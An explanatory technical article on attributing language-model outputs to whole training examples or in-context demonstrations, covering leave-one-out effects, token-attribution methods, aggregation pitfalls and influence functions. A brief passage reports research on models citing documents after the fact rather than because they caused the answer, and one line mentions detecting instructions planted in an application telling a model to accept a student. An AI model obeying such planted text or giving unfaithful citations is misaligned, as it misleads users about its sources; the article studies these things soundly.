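# Attributing model outputs to whole input examples rather than individual tokens

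## What does it mean for a whole example to have produced an output?

A language model is a program that continues text, and attribution is the practice of tracing one of its outputs back to the inputs responsible for it. Many attribution methods score single words. Others score whole examples: a complete document from which the model learned, or a complete worked case that a user placed in front of a question. A small case shows how the two kinds of score differ. Take the following prompt (the text a user gives the model), in which four film reviews carry labels and a fifth line has none:

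1. "A warm and funny film." Positive.
2. "I can't say this film is wonderful." Negative.
3. "Two hours I won't get back." Negative.
4. "The cast is superb." Positive.
5. "I can say this is a beautiful place."

Suppose the model wrongly outputs "negative". One can ask which word mattered, perhaps "say", which lines 2 and 5 share, or the label "negative" itself. One can also ask which review mattered, and the direct way to find out is to delete each review in turn, with its label, and see whether the answer changes. Lines 2 and 5 come from Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026). *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* uses the pair to illustrate how a correctly labelled review can still mislead a model. The other reviews and the wrong answer are invented.

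A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces its output one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far, including its own earlier output. Each labelled review above is a demonstration, a complete input-answer pair in the prompt. The fifth line is the query, the unanswered input for which the model has to predict an answer. In-context learning means that the model learns a task from such demonstrations without any change to the model itself. Prompts can also contain documents or search results, and a "source" is any passage of the prompt that is kept or removed as a unit.

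*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy fell only marginally. The demonstrations still mattered because they showed the model which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and what format to follow. An example could therefore matter even when the correctness of its label made little difference, which is a reason to treat the influence of a word and the influence of a whole example as separate questions. The finding applies to models of that time, and Qiu and colleagues cite later work in which larger models did follow altered labels.

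Hiding a word and removing an example also give different results in practice. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) scores each demonstration by testing it against the others, either hiding only its label or removing it entirely. Hiding the label led to better performance, because removing the whole demonstration left a prompt too unlike the one in final use. This result concerns how to weight demonstrations well, and doesn't show that hiding the label more accurately measures what a demonstration contributed. Token-level methods such as integrated gradients and LIME score each input token, so they need a further step to produce a score for a whole example.

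### Two places an example can sit

A model's parameters are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns any input into probabilities. During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a loss measures how bad the prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training then uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one slope per parameter, to adjust each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A training example is one complete document or input-answer pair, and it affects later outputs only through the parameters it helped to set.

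A demonstration leaves the parameters alone. The model reads it, and once the prompt is gone, so is its effect.

Studying the effect of an in-context example takes far less compute than studying the effect of a training example. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) notes that "training" on a subset of in-context examples just means prompting with that subset, so testing a different subset takes more runs of the model but no gradient updates. The equivalent experiment for a training example is to retrain the model without it, which takes n retrainings for n examples (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). This is impractical for large models. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages,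 and testing every passage this way would take 365 million retrainings. Influence functions avoid the retraining by using gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing an example.

### The leave-one-out effect

Cheap or not, the experiment has the same form in both places. Choose some number f that describes the output. Then

effect of example i = f(all examples) − f(all examples except i).

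The leave-one-out effect of an example is the score of an output when the example is included, minus its score when the example is left out. Leaving out a training example means using a model trained without it, while leaving out a demonstration means running the same model with a shorter prompt. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies this definition to sources in a prompt, using the log-probability of the model's original response as the score. With N sources, this takes N + 1 runs of the model, one with the full prompt and one without each source. Every run scores the original response, because generating a new one each time would not measure how the sources affected the original.

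The definition requires a choice of f. The usual choices are the probability of the answer, its log-probability, the loss, and a margin, which is the answer's lead over a rival answer. The first thing to check is the sign, because a positive effect means the example made the answer more likely if f is a probability, but less likely if f is the loss. The order of subtraction also varies between papers. Qiu and colleagues subtract the error with the demonstration from the error without it, so a positive effect means the demonstration helped.

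Does the choice change which example comes out on top? For a single query, probability, log-probability and loss always agree on the order, apart from the sign, because each rises or falls steadily with the others. A margin can disagree. Suppose the film prompt allowed a third label, "neutral", and the model gave these (invented) probabilities:

| Prompt | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
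| All four demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without demonstration 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Without demonstration 3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Removing demonstration 3 lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.12, and removing demonstration 1 lowers it by 0.10, so demonstration 3 matters slightly more by this measure. Let f instead be the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". Removing demonstration 1 lowers this margin by 0.47, nearly six times the 0.08 drop from removing demonstration 3. Both rankings are correct, because demonstration 3 mostly lowered the probability of "neutral", which has little effect on the margin between "positive" and "negative".

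Probability and log-probability can weigh the same effects differently when comparing across queries. Suppose removing an example takes the answer from 0.99 to 0.89 on one query and from 0.11 to 0.01 on another. The probability drops by 0.10 both times, but the log-probability (using natural logarithms) drops by 0.11 and 2.40, so the second query would dominate any average. A third option is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which drops by 2.50 on both queries. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits its scores to logits for a different reason: probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1, which makes them an awkward target for a linear model.

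The choice also has consequences at scale. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method that uses a margin, on finding sentences that state a given fact among 19.6 million candidates. It scored 0.001 on a scale where 1 means such a sentence always comes first, while their own method, which uses the loss, scored 0.365. They attribute much of the failure to the margin gradients and to how TRAK corrects and scales gradients. The comparison doesn't isolate the margin, so it is only suggestive evidence about f.

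All of these measures can register a large change when the model's claim stays the same. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* with a question about the diameter of the moon. A model answers "3,475 kilometers", but without some training document it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The claim is the same, yet the loss on the original wording might change a lot. As a direction for future work, they propose an f that registers a change only when the new answer no longer implies the old one, so "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count as a change and the answer in meters would not, but the methods they survey use the loss.

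For a long output, the analyst must also choose which part f describes. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified this part, the measure, what stays fixed and which inputs may receive credit. In his example, a model translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If those words stay fixed and only the prompt may receive credit, it goes to "black". In his test on 120 factual questions, with integrated gradients, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. Someone debugging a false statement could wrongly conclude from such scores that the prompt had little to do with it.

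### One query or many

Everything so far concerns one query. People who choose demonstrations or clean datasets usually want to know how useful an example is across many queries, which is a different quantity. For demonstrations, Nguyen and Wong define it as the average accuracy of prompts that include the example minus the average accuracy of prompts that omit it. They drew enough random prompts from a pool of 400 examples per task for each example to appear in at least 30 prompts on average. Prompts built from the top-scoring examples beat prompts built from the bottom-scoring ones by up to 16.3% on LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model.

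A demonstration can have an average value of zero and still have a large effect on every query, if it corrects the answers to half of them and spoils the other half. Accuracy is also a coarse choice of f, because the effect on any single query is exactly zero unless the answer changes between right and wrong.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) separates the two levels. It first measures how much a demonstration lowers the difficulty of one probe query, then combines the results over many probes, giving more weight to those further in meaning from the demonstration. It adds the demonstration to a prompt that lacks it, whereas leave-one-out removes the demonstration from a full prompt. The two methods can give different results when other demonstrations in the prompt overlap with the one being measured.

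A correct example does not always have a positive value either. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested prompts with one demonstration on tasks where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and found many cases in which the choice of demonstration mattered. On one of the datasets, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were better calibrated with no demonstration than with any single one. Qiu and colleagues edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "can say" to "can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 demonstrations were edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing the reviews with neutral factual sentences did only mild damage, so the harm came from something more specific than a disrupted prompt. Accuracy barely changed for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models, which are much newer.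 Because these experiments replaced demonstrations in bulk, they show that a set of correct demonstrations can do harm, but they don't measure how much harm any one of them did.

### Cause and support

"This example produced the output" is a claim about cause. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the example supports the output, meaning that reading the example would give someone grounds to believe the output. Worledge and colleagues call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. Support, unlike cause, doesn't depend on the model. If another model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it, but the causes could be entirely different.

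An example can support an output without causing it, and the reverse can also happen. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany, and cites a document in the prompt that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have learned the answer in training and picked the document afterwards because it matched. In that case, deleting the document would not change the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the reverse, where a model misreads a sentence in its prompt and states something false. Nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but the misread sentence caused it, so a person fixing the error needs to see that sentence.

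Wallat and colleagues also looked for after-the-fact citation in Command R+, a 2024 model that its maker had trained to cite documents. They took short phrases that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, appended them to other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A matching phrase is therefore often enough for a citation. The abstract presents the 57% as a share of citations that lack a causal basis, which seems too strong, because the experiment measured how often the model cited documents with added phrases and never removed the documents behind ordinary citations.

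Training data has the same gap. A model correctly stated that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage that Chang and colleagues' method ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and did not support the claim. They suggest that the model may have guessed from an association between names and nationalities.

### Why people want example-level answers

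Debugging is the most obvious use. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 factual prompts that their model had got wrong and searched its training data for the source of each wrong answer. For 28.5% of the prompts, the search found a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model had answered actor. Data curation is a similar use, because an example that raises the loss on many queries may be mislabelled. Finding such labelling errors is one of the standard uses that Zhu and Cangelosi review.

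Checking citations calls for both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues discuss a lawyer with a machine-written document. The lawyer needs sources that support the document's legal claims, whether or not the model has seen them, and may also want to know which training documents its concepts came from. In conference slides on *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) add another use for attribution, which is detecting planted instructions, such as a line in an application that tells the model to accept the student.

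The same slides propose rewarding people who supply useful text according to its attribution scores. Payment is probably the most demanding use on the list. It requires scores over many queries, while debugging can require only one. Every contributor must also be identified, and, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the scores must be the same each time they are computed.

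## How do token scores become a score for an example, and what is lost?

The usual way to score a demonstration is to add up the scores of its tokens. The sum equals the effect of removing the demonstration if each token contributes independently. Tokens in a demonstration rarely do, because the model learns little from a label like "Negative" without the review beside it.

### Five ways to score a token

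A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model computes with. We write x_i for the embedding of token i and X for the whole prompt, with f as before. The gradients in this section measure how fast f changes as the embeddings change, with the model's parameters held fixed.

The simplest method, token erasure, is the leave-one-out effect with a token in place of an example:

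score of token i = f(X) − f(X without token i).

Researchers remove an input in different ways. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set it to zero. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, stop the model from attending to the token in any layer, so that the other tokens keep their positions. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend replacing the input with something of the same kind, such as another city for "Palm Coast", because removing only "Palm" would leave a place name that doesn't occur in natural text.

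The gradient norm needs no removals at all. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of f along every coordinate of every embedding, and a norm reduces each token's list of slopes to its overall size:

score of token i = ‖∂f/∂x_i‖.

Ye and colleagues use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the slopes. The result measures sensitivity, or how fast the output would change if the embedding moved slightly, rather than how much the token contributed. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, but investments of, say, 100,000 and 1,000 would contribute 105,000 and 10,000, so the investment with the smaller slope would account for most of the capital. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the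 same problem in a regression test, where plain gradients gave every linear input a score of about 1, whatever its effect on a given prediction.

Input times gradient brings the size of the embedding back in, by taking the dot product of the embedding and its gradient:

score of token i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

This is a straight-line estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and it can be negative. The estimate can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though the input is the only reason f is 1.

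Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the slope at many points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input X′ that stands for the absence of any signal, which for text is an all-zero embedding at every position. They then draw a straight path from the baseline to the real prompt, along which all the embeddings grow from zero to full size at the same rate. The score is the distance that the token's embedding travels, multiplied by its average slope on the way:

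score of token i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂x_i dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered. A sum over 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5% on the models of 2017, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

The method's best-known property is completeness, meaning the scores of all the tokens add up to f(X) − f(X′). Completeness doesn't determine what the scores of a single example's tokens add up to. The total is also relative to the all-zero input, which Sundararajan and colleagues concede is not a valid input for a text model, so it can differ from the effect of deleting the whole prompt.

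Even the total can be wrong in some newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and changing the input can change which ones it uses. These switches make the output jump, but the gradient doesn't capture the jumps. Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in f on one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the gap with 200 points to 17%. The token rankings still beat random ones on most outputs, so the scores can be useful even when completeness fails, but their sum is hard to interpret.

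The choice of f also matters more here than for removal, where probability and log-probability always give the same order. With integrated gradients, Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the two (1 would mean the same order). The slopes of probability and log-probability differ by a factor that changes along the path, so the two averages weight parts of the path differently.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Why Should I Trust You?*, works with any model that one can run, because it uses no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts f from which words were kept:

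predicted f = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d.

Here z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 if absent. The fit minimises the squared error, with more weight on copies closer to the original text, and the coefficient β_j is the score of word j. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that can receive a score, to keep the explanation readable. If the cap is ten, an example with no words in the top ten gets a score of exactly zero.

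### From tokens to an example

Gradient methods combine numbers twice, first across the coordinates of an embedding to score a token, and then across tokens to score an example. Ye and colleagues add up the token scores in the second step. They also tested the maximum, which takes the example's highest token score, and found similar overall trends in their experiments on demonstrations. In a third version, they averaged the embeddings of an example's tokens and scored the average as one unit. Other options are the mean of the token scores, the sum of the top few and the sum of absolute values. For erasure, Ye and colleagues remove the whole example at once instead of aggregating token scores.

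Each rule works for only some outputs, even when the token scores are reasonable. The table below uses invented outputs in which every token has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Example A contains the tokens named a, and example B contains those named b. The token scores come from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

| Output f | Effect of removing A, B | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Sum of absolute values |
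|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·(a1 + … + a10) + 0.5·b | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| a1·b, with nine idle tokens in A | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| a1 − a2 + 0.5·b | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| a1·a2·b | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |

Taking the mean lowers an example's score if it contains words that have little effect, and taking the maximum gives a low score to an example whose effect is spread over many tokens. The sum avoids both problems, but it fails in the last row, where A gets twice B's score only because A has two tokens.

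The output a1 − a2 + 0.5·b shows the problem with discarding the sign of token scores. Token a1 raises the output and a2 lowers it by the same amount, so removing example A changes nothing, yet the sum of absolute values ranks A far above B. Gradient norms have the same problem. The slopes for a1 and a2 are 1 and −1, but both have a norm of 1, so the token that supports the answer gets the same score as the token that works against it. No aggregation rule can restore the sign afterward. Ye and colleagues also use a contrastive version, which takes the gradient of the answer's probability minus that of a rival answer. This makes the comparison more specific, but the score is still a norm, so it has no sign.

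For the same reason, a demonstration that pushes the model towards a wrong answer can get as high a gradient-norm score as one that pushes it towards the right answer. This may not matter to someone looking for influential examples of either kind, but it is a problem for someone choosing which demonstrations to keep.

Unsigned sums also grow with every token, whatever its content. In Nguyen's test with integrated gradients, formatting tokens, such as the markers between speakers' turns, accounted for 36% of the total absolute score, more than the question did. Much of that share came from the marker at the start of the text. Including such tokens in an example's total would credit the example for its formatting.

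### Why the sum can differ from the effect of removal

Adding up token scores can count the same loss twice when tokens interact. For example, suppose an input contains only two tokens, a1 and a2, both with the value 1, and the output is f = a1·a2. Erasing either token changes the output from 1 to 0, so each token scores 1 and the sum is 2. Removing the whole example also changes the output from 1 to 0, so its effect is only 1.

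Now suppose that either token is enough on its own, as "superb" and "wonderful" might be in a review that contains both. We can write this as f = a1 + a2 − a1·a2. Erasing one token leaves the output at 1, so each token scores zero and their sum is zero. Removing the whole example, however, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Token erasure would therefore rank this example the same as one that has no effect on the output.

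The next table gives the summed scores for both outputs, and for a third output that needs all the tokens of two examples.

| Output f | Example | Erasure | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME | Effect of removing the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1·a2 | a1 and a2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 + a2 − a1·a2 | a1 and a2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1·a2·b | A: a1 and a2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1 |
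| a1·a2·b | B: b | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1 |

Gradient norms give the same numbers as input times gradient here, because every token has the value 1 and no slope is negative.

Integrated gradients succeeds where erasure fails in the first two rows because it moves all the tokens together. Ancona and colleagues show that erasure to zero can also be written as a token's value times an average slope. In erasure, though, only the erased token moves while the others stay at full size. For f = a1·a2, the slope with respect to a1 is a2. This slope stays at 1 while a1 is erased, but it climbs from 0 to 1 along the path of integrated gradients, averaging 1/2. Integrated gradients therefore gives each token 1/2, and the sum is correct.

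The sum of the token scores is correct only because the example is the entire input, so completeness guarantees the total. If the input also contains a second example, as in f = a1·a2·b, where a1 and a2 come from example A and b from example B, completeness guarantees only the combined total for A and B, not how much of it belongs to each.

The LIME column comes from formulas in Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If the output is 1 only when p particular words are all present, these formulas imply a coefficient of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for each of those words. That is 1/2 when p is 2 and 0.3 when p is 3. The approximation assumes a long text and equal weight for every sample. By default, LIME gives more weight to lightly edited copies, which moves its scores towards those from plain erasure. The sum for a1·a2 rises to about 1.3, and the sum for the case where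 either token is enough falls to about 0.7.

The same thing happens in real networks as in these toy outputs. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. The scores highlighted the main subject only when the patches were larger. If a network can recognise an object from many overlapping clues, covering one small piece hardly changes its output.

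### How length earns credit

For the output a1·a2·b, removing A has exactly the same effect as removing B, but all four methods in the table give A twice B's score. With integrated gradients, the slope for each token at fraction α of the path is α², which averages 1/3. Each token gets 1/3, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3.

If two examples have m and k necessary tokens, the same calculation assigns m/(m + k) of the credit to the first. A 20-token demonstration paired with a 5-token one would get 80% if every token were necessary, even though the model needed both demonstrations equally. This is an extreme case, since real prompts contain many words the model could do without. How much length distorts actual rankings has to be measured.

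No token-level method that is both symmetric and complete can avoid this problem. Symmetry, which Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods, means that inputs with identical roles and values get identical scores. The three tokens in a1·a2·b are interchangeable, so such a method must give each of them 1/3, and adding up the scores gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. The problem comes from treating the token as the unit, because the symmetry between A and B is lost when the method treats the input as three separate tokens.

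Shapley values make this easy to see. They come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its players. Put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much the earnings change when each player joins. A player's Shapley value is the average change over all orders, or

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every set S of players that lacks i. The values add up to the difference between the full team and no team, as completeness requires.

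Shapley values can treat either tokens or whole examples as the players. Suppose example A contains tokens a1 and a2, example B contains token b, and the output is a1·a2·b. The output stays at 0 until the last player is added, so that player gets all the credit. If the tokens are the players, each comes last in a third of the orders, so A's two tokens together get 2/3 of the credit. If the examples are the players, A and B each come last in half of the orders and get 1/2.

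Neither Shapley division matches the leave-one-out effect, which is 1 for both examples. No complete method can match it here, because the two effects add up to 2 while the output is 1. An analyst who wants to know the effect of removing A should report 1, and one who wants to divide the credit should report 1/2. Both figures rank A and B equally.

Even for dividing credit, theory doesn't determine a single answer. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1 because it limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

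Exact Shapley values need a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n players. Four demonstrations take 16 runs, but a 200-token prompt would take far more than any computer could perform, so practitioners average over a sample of random orders instead. Miglani and colleagues treated four labelled reviews as players while a model classified "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" All four got negative values, from −0.04 to −0.28, so each demonstration lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, "Positive". A positive review got the lowest value. This is one illustration on one query, but it shows an advantage of using whole examples as units, because the scores keep their signs and nobody has to choose an aggregation rule. The software they used also lets users group any set of tokens and remove them together.

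The Owen value, another idea from game theory, gives token scores that add up to the right total for each example. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group, here the tokens of one example, arrive together. In a1·a2·b, token b then arrives last half the time, and a1 and a2 each arrive last a quarter of the time, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A's tokens add up to 1/2, the Shapley value of A as a single player. The totals always match, because the changes recorded as an example's tokens join one after another add up to the change from adding the whole example. However, the analyst has to declare the groups before computing any scores, so the Owen value can't repair token scores already computed without them.

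### How rarely LIME removes a whole example

LIME may also never sample a text in which the whole example is missing. If each token in a 20-token example independently had a one-half chance of being removed, all 20 would be missing with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million samples, and LIME takes 5,000 samples by default. The surrogate model would almost certainly have no data on what happens without the example, so the sum of the 20 token coefficients would be an extrapolation from texts missing only some of those tokens.

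LIME's own text sampler works differently. As Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, the sampler first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, where d is the number of distinct words in the text. It then removes a random set of that size. Some samples therefore lose almost everything. The probability that p particular words all disappear is

(d + 1) / (d(p + 1)),

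which for 20 words in a long prompt is about 1/21. Out of 5,000 samples, roughly 240 would lack the whole example.

That is far better than one in a million, but most of these samples are of little use, because a 20-word example usually disappears completely only when nearly all the other words do too. In a prompt with 200 distinct words, the samples that lack the example keep on average about 8 of the other 180 words. How the model behaves when given a few stray words has little bearing on how it behaves when only that example is removed.

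The weights then remove most of what influence these samples have. A sample that has lost a fraction t of its words gets the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)),

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth, with a default of 0.25. For a long prompt, the samples that lack the entire 20-word example carry only about 0.1% of the total weight in the fit. The sampler has practically no chance of drawing the one text that matters for a leave-one-out effect, with the example gone and everything else in place. LIME's summed score is still right if the words contribute independently, which is exactly the assumption in doubt.

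Repeated words cause another problem, because LIME's default text sampler removes every occurrence of a word together. In the film prompt from the previous section, "film" appears in demonstrations 1 and 2, and "Positive" labels demonstrations 1 and 4. Each word gets a single coefficient, and the fit gives no way to divide it between the examples. Demonstrations are especially likely to share labels, so the default sampler is particularly poorly suited to them. Giving every position its own variable would solve this, but would require estimating many more coefficients.

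Long prompts also make the estimates less stable. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses the same sampler and has LIME replace each removed word with a token for unknown words, so a heavily edited sample of a long prompt consists mostly of those tokens. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number their theorem requires rises with the ninth power of d. That many samples are sufficient, though far fewer may be enough. Even in their texts of a few dozen distinct words, the choice of bandwidth could turn a word's coefficient from negative to positive. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared explanations made with different numbers of samples against those made with the default 5,000. Similarity fell by 16% to 28.5% on average, and by more on longer documents. A prompt with dozens of demonstrations is longer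 than most of the texts in such tests.

### What theory proves about groups

In a linear model, the scores of an example's tokens add up to the exact effect of setting those tokens to zero. This holds for the attribution methods considered in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), which are complete, meet a sensitivity condition, and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For a sufficiently smooth model, any such method equals input times gradient plus a remainder, so the methods can differ only in the remainder. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero and every token contributes its value times a fixed coefficient, so the methods all give the same scores.

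For other models, Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n, the property that scores need for their sums to be exact. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n inputs, the scores add up to the change in output from removing that set. Completeness is the special case where the set contains all the inputs. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), no attribution method exactly satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n.

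With n = 1, Sensitivity-n requires each score to equal the effect of removing that input alone. With n = 2, the effect of removing any pair must then equal the sum of the two separate effects, which is false for a1·a2. Scores can therefore satisfy Sensitivity-n at every n only if the output has no such interactions. Researchers instead use it as a graded test, in which they remove random sets of inputs and measure how well the summed scores correlate with the actual changes in output. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* adds a version that removes whole segments of an image, the visual counterpart of removing whole examples from a prompt.

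Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) give a more general negative result. As Nguyen summarises it, they prove that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on certain well-defined tasks, such as identifying inputs that a model relies on by mistake. Completeness and linearity alone therefore don't make a method useful, but the theorem doesn't establish that the scores fail on every model. Nguyen adds that the theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, where the method isn't complete. The tasks in his summary concern individual inputs, so the result bears only indirectly on sums over examples.

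Some methods score a set of inputs directly instead of summing token scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) examines those that work by removing inputs. It proves that they meet two consistency conditions exactly when the score of a set is a weighted sum of differences of a particular form. For a pair of tokens, a1 and a2, each difference is the output with both, minus the output with only a1, minus the output with only a2, plus the output with neither. The method computes this difference with various combinations of the other inputs present.

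This quantity measures interaction, the difference between the tokens' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. With no other inputs present, it is 1 for a1·a2, −1 when either token is enough, and 0 for a1 + a2. The effects of removing both tokens are 1, 1 and 2, respectively. This kind of group score is therefore unsuitable for ranking demonstrations by how much the output depends on them. A demonstration whose twenty tokens each contributed independently would score zero, even if removing it changed the output more than removing any other demonstration.

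## How can a training example be scored without retraining the model?

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, 2,550 times to measure the leave-one-out effects of only 50 training examples. They averaged over 50 random seeds because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. For each seed, they trained one model on a reduced training set of 1,024 examples and 50 more models, each with one of the 50 examples left out. The same procedure for all 232,585 blocks of text in the full corpus would take more than 11 million runs.

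Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The method works out what would happen if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing it entirely.

### From a small change in weight to a removed example

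Let z₁, …, z_n be the training examples, θ the parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ).

At the minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n removes the example, because it cancels the example's share of the average. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to a point where the new gradient is zero:

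∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For a small move, the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the curvature times Δ. The curvature of R is its Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that records how the slope along each parameter changes as each parameter moves. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, this leaves

ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0.

The term ε∇²L(z, θ̂) is the example's own contribution to the curvature. When ε is tiny, this term hardly matters, so Koh and Liang drop it and get Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). With ε = −1/n,

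change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The last step carries this change to the query q. The query's loss changes by about its own gradient times the change in parameters:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The score is the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Many papers leave out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example.

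In the scores below, a positive value means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example helped. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to the example, which reverses the sign, so their helpful examples have negative scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in *Under the Influence* and also use the removal version.

### The formula on four numbers

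Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and trains on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 4. Removing 10 leaves a mean of 2, so the true change in θ is −2.

The gradient for the number 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient θ − z rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The formula therefore predicts a change of (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

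The gap comes from the dropped term. Removing 10 removes its quarter of the curvature, which leaves 3/4 instead of 1. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the true change, exactly −2. For the mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million numbers the error is one part in a million.

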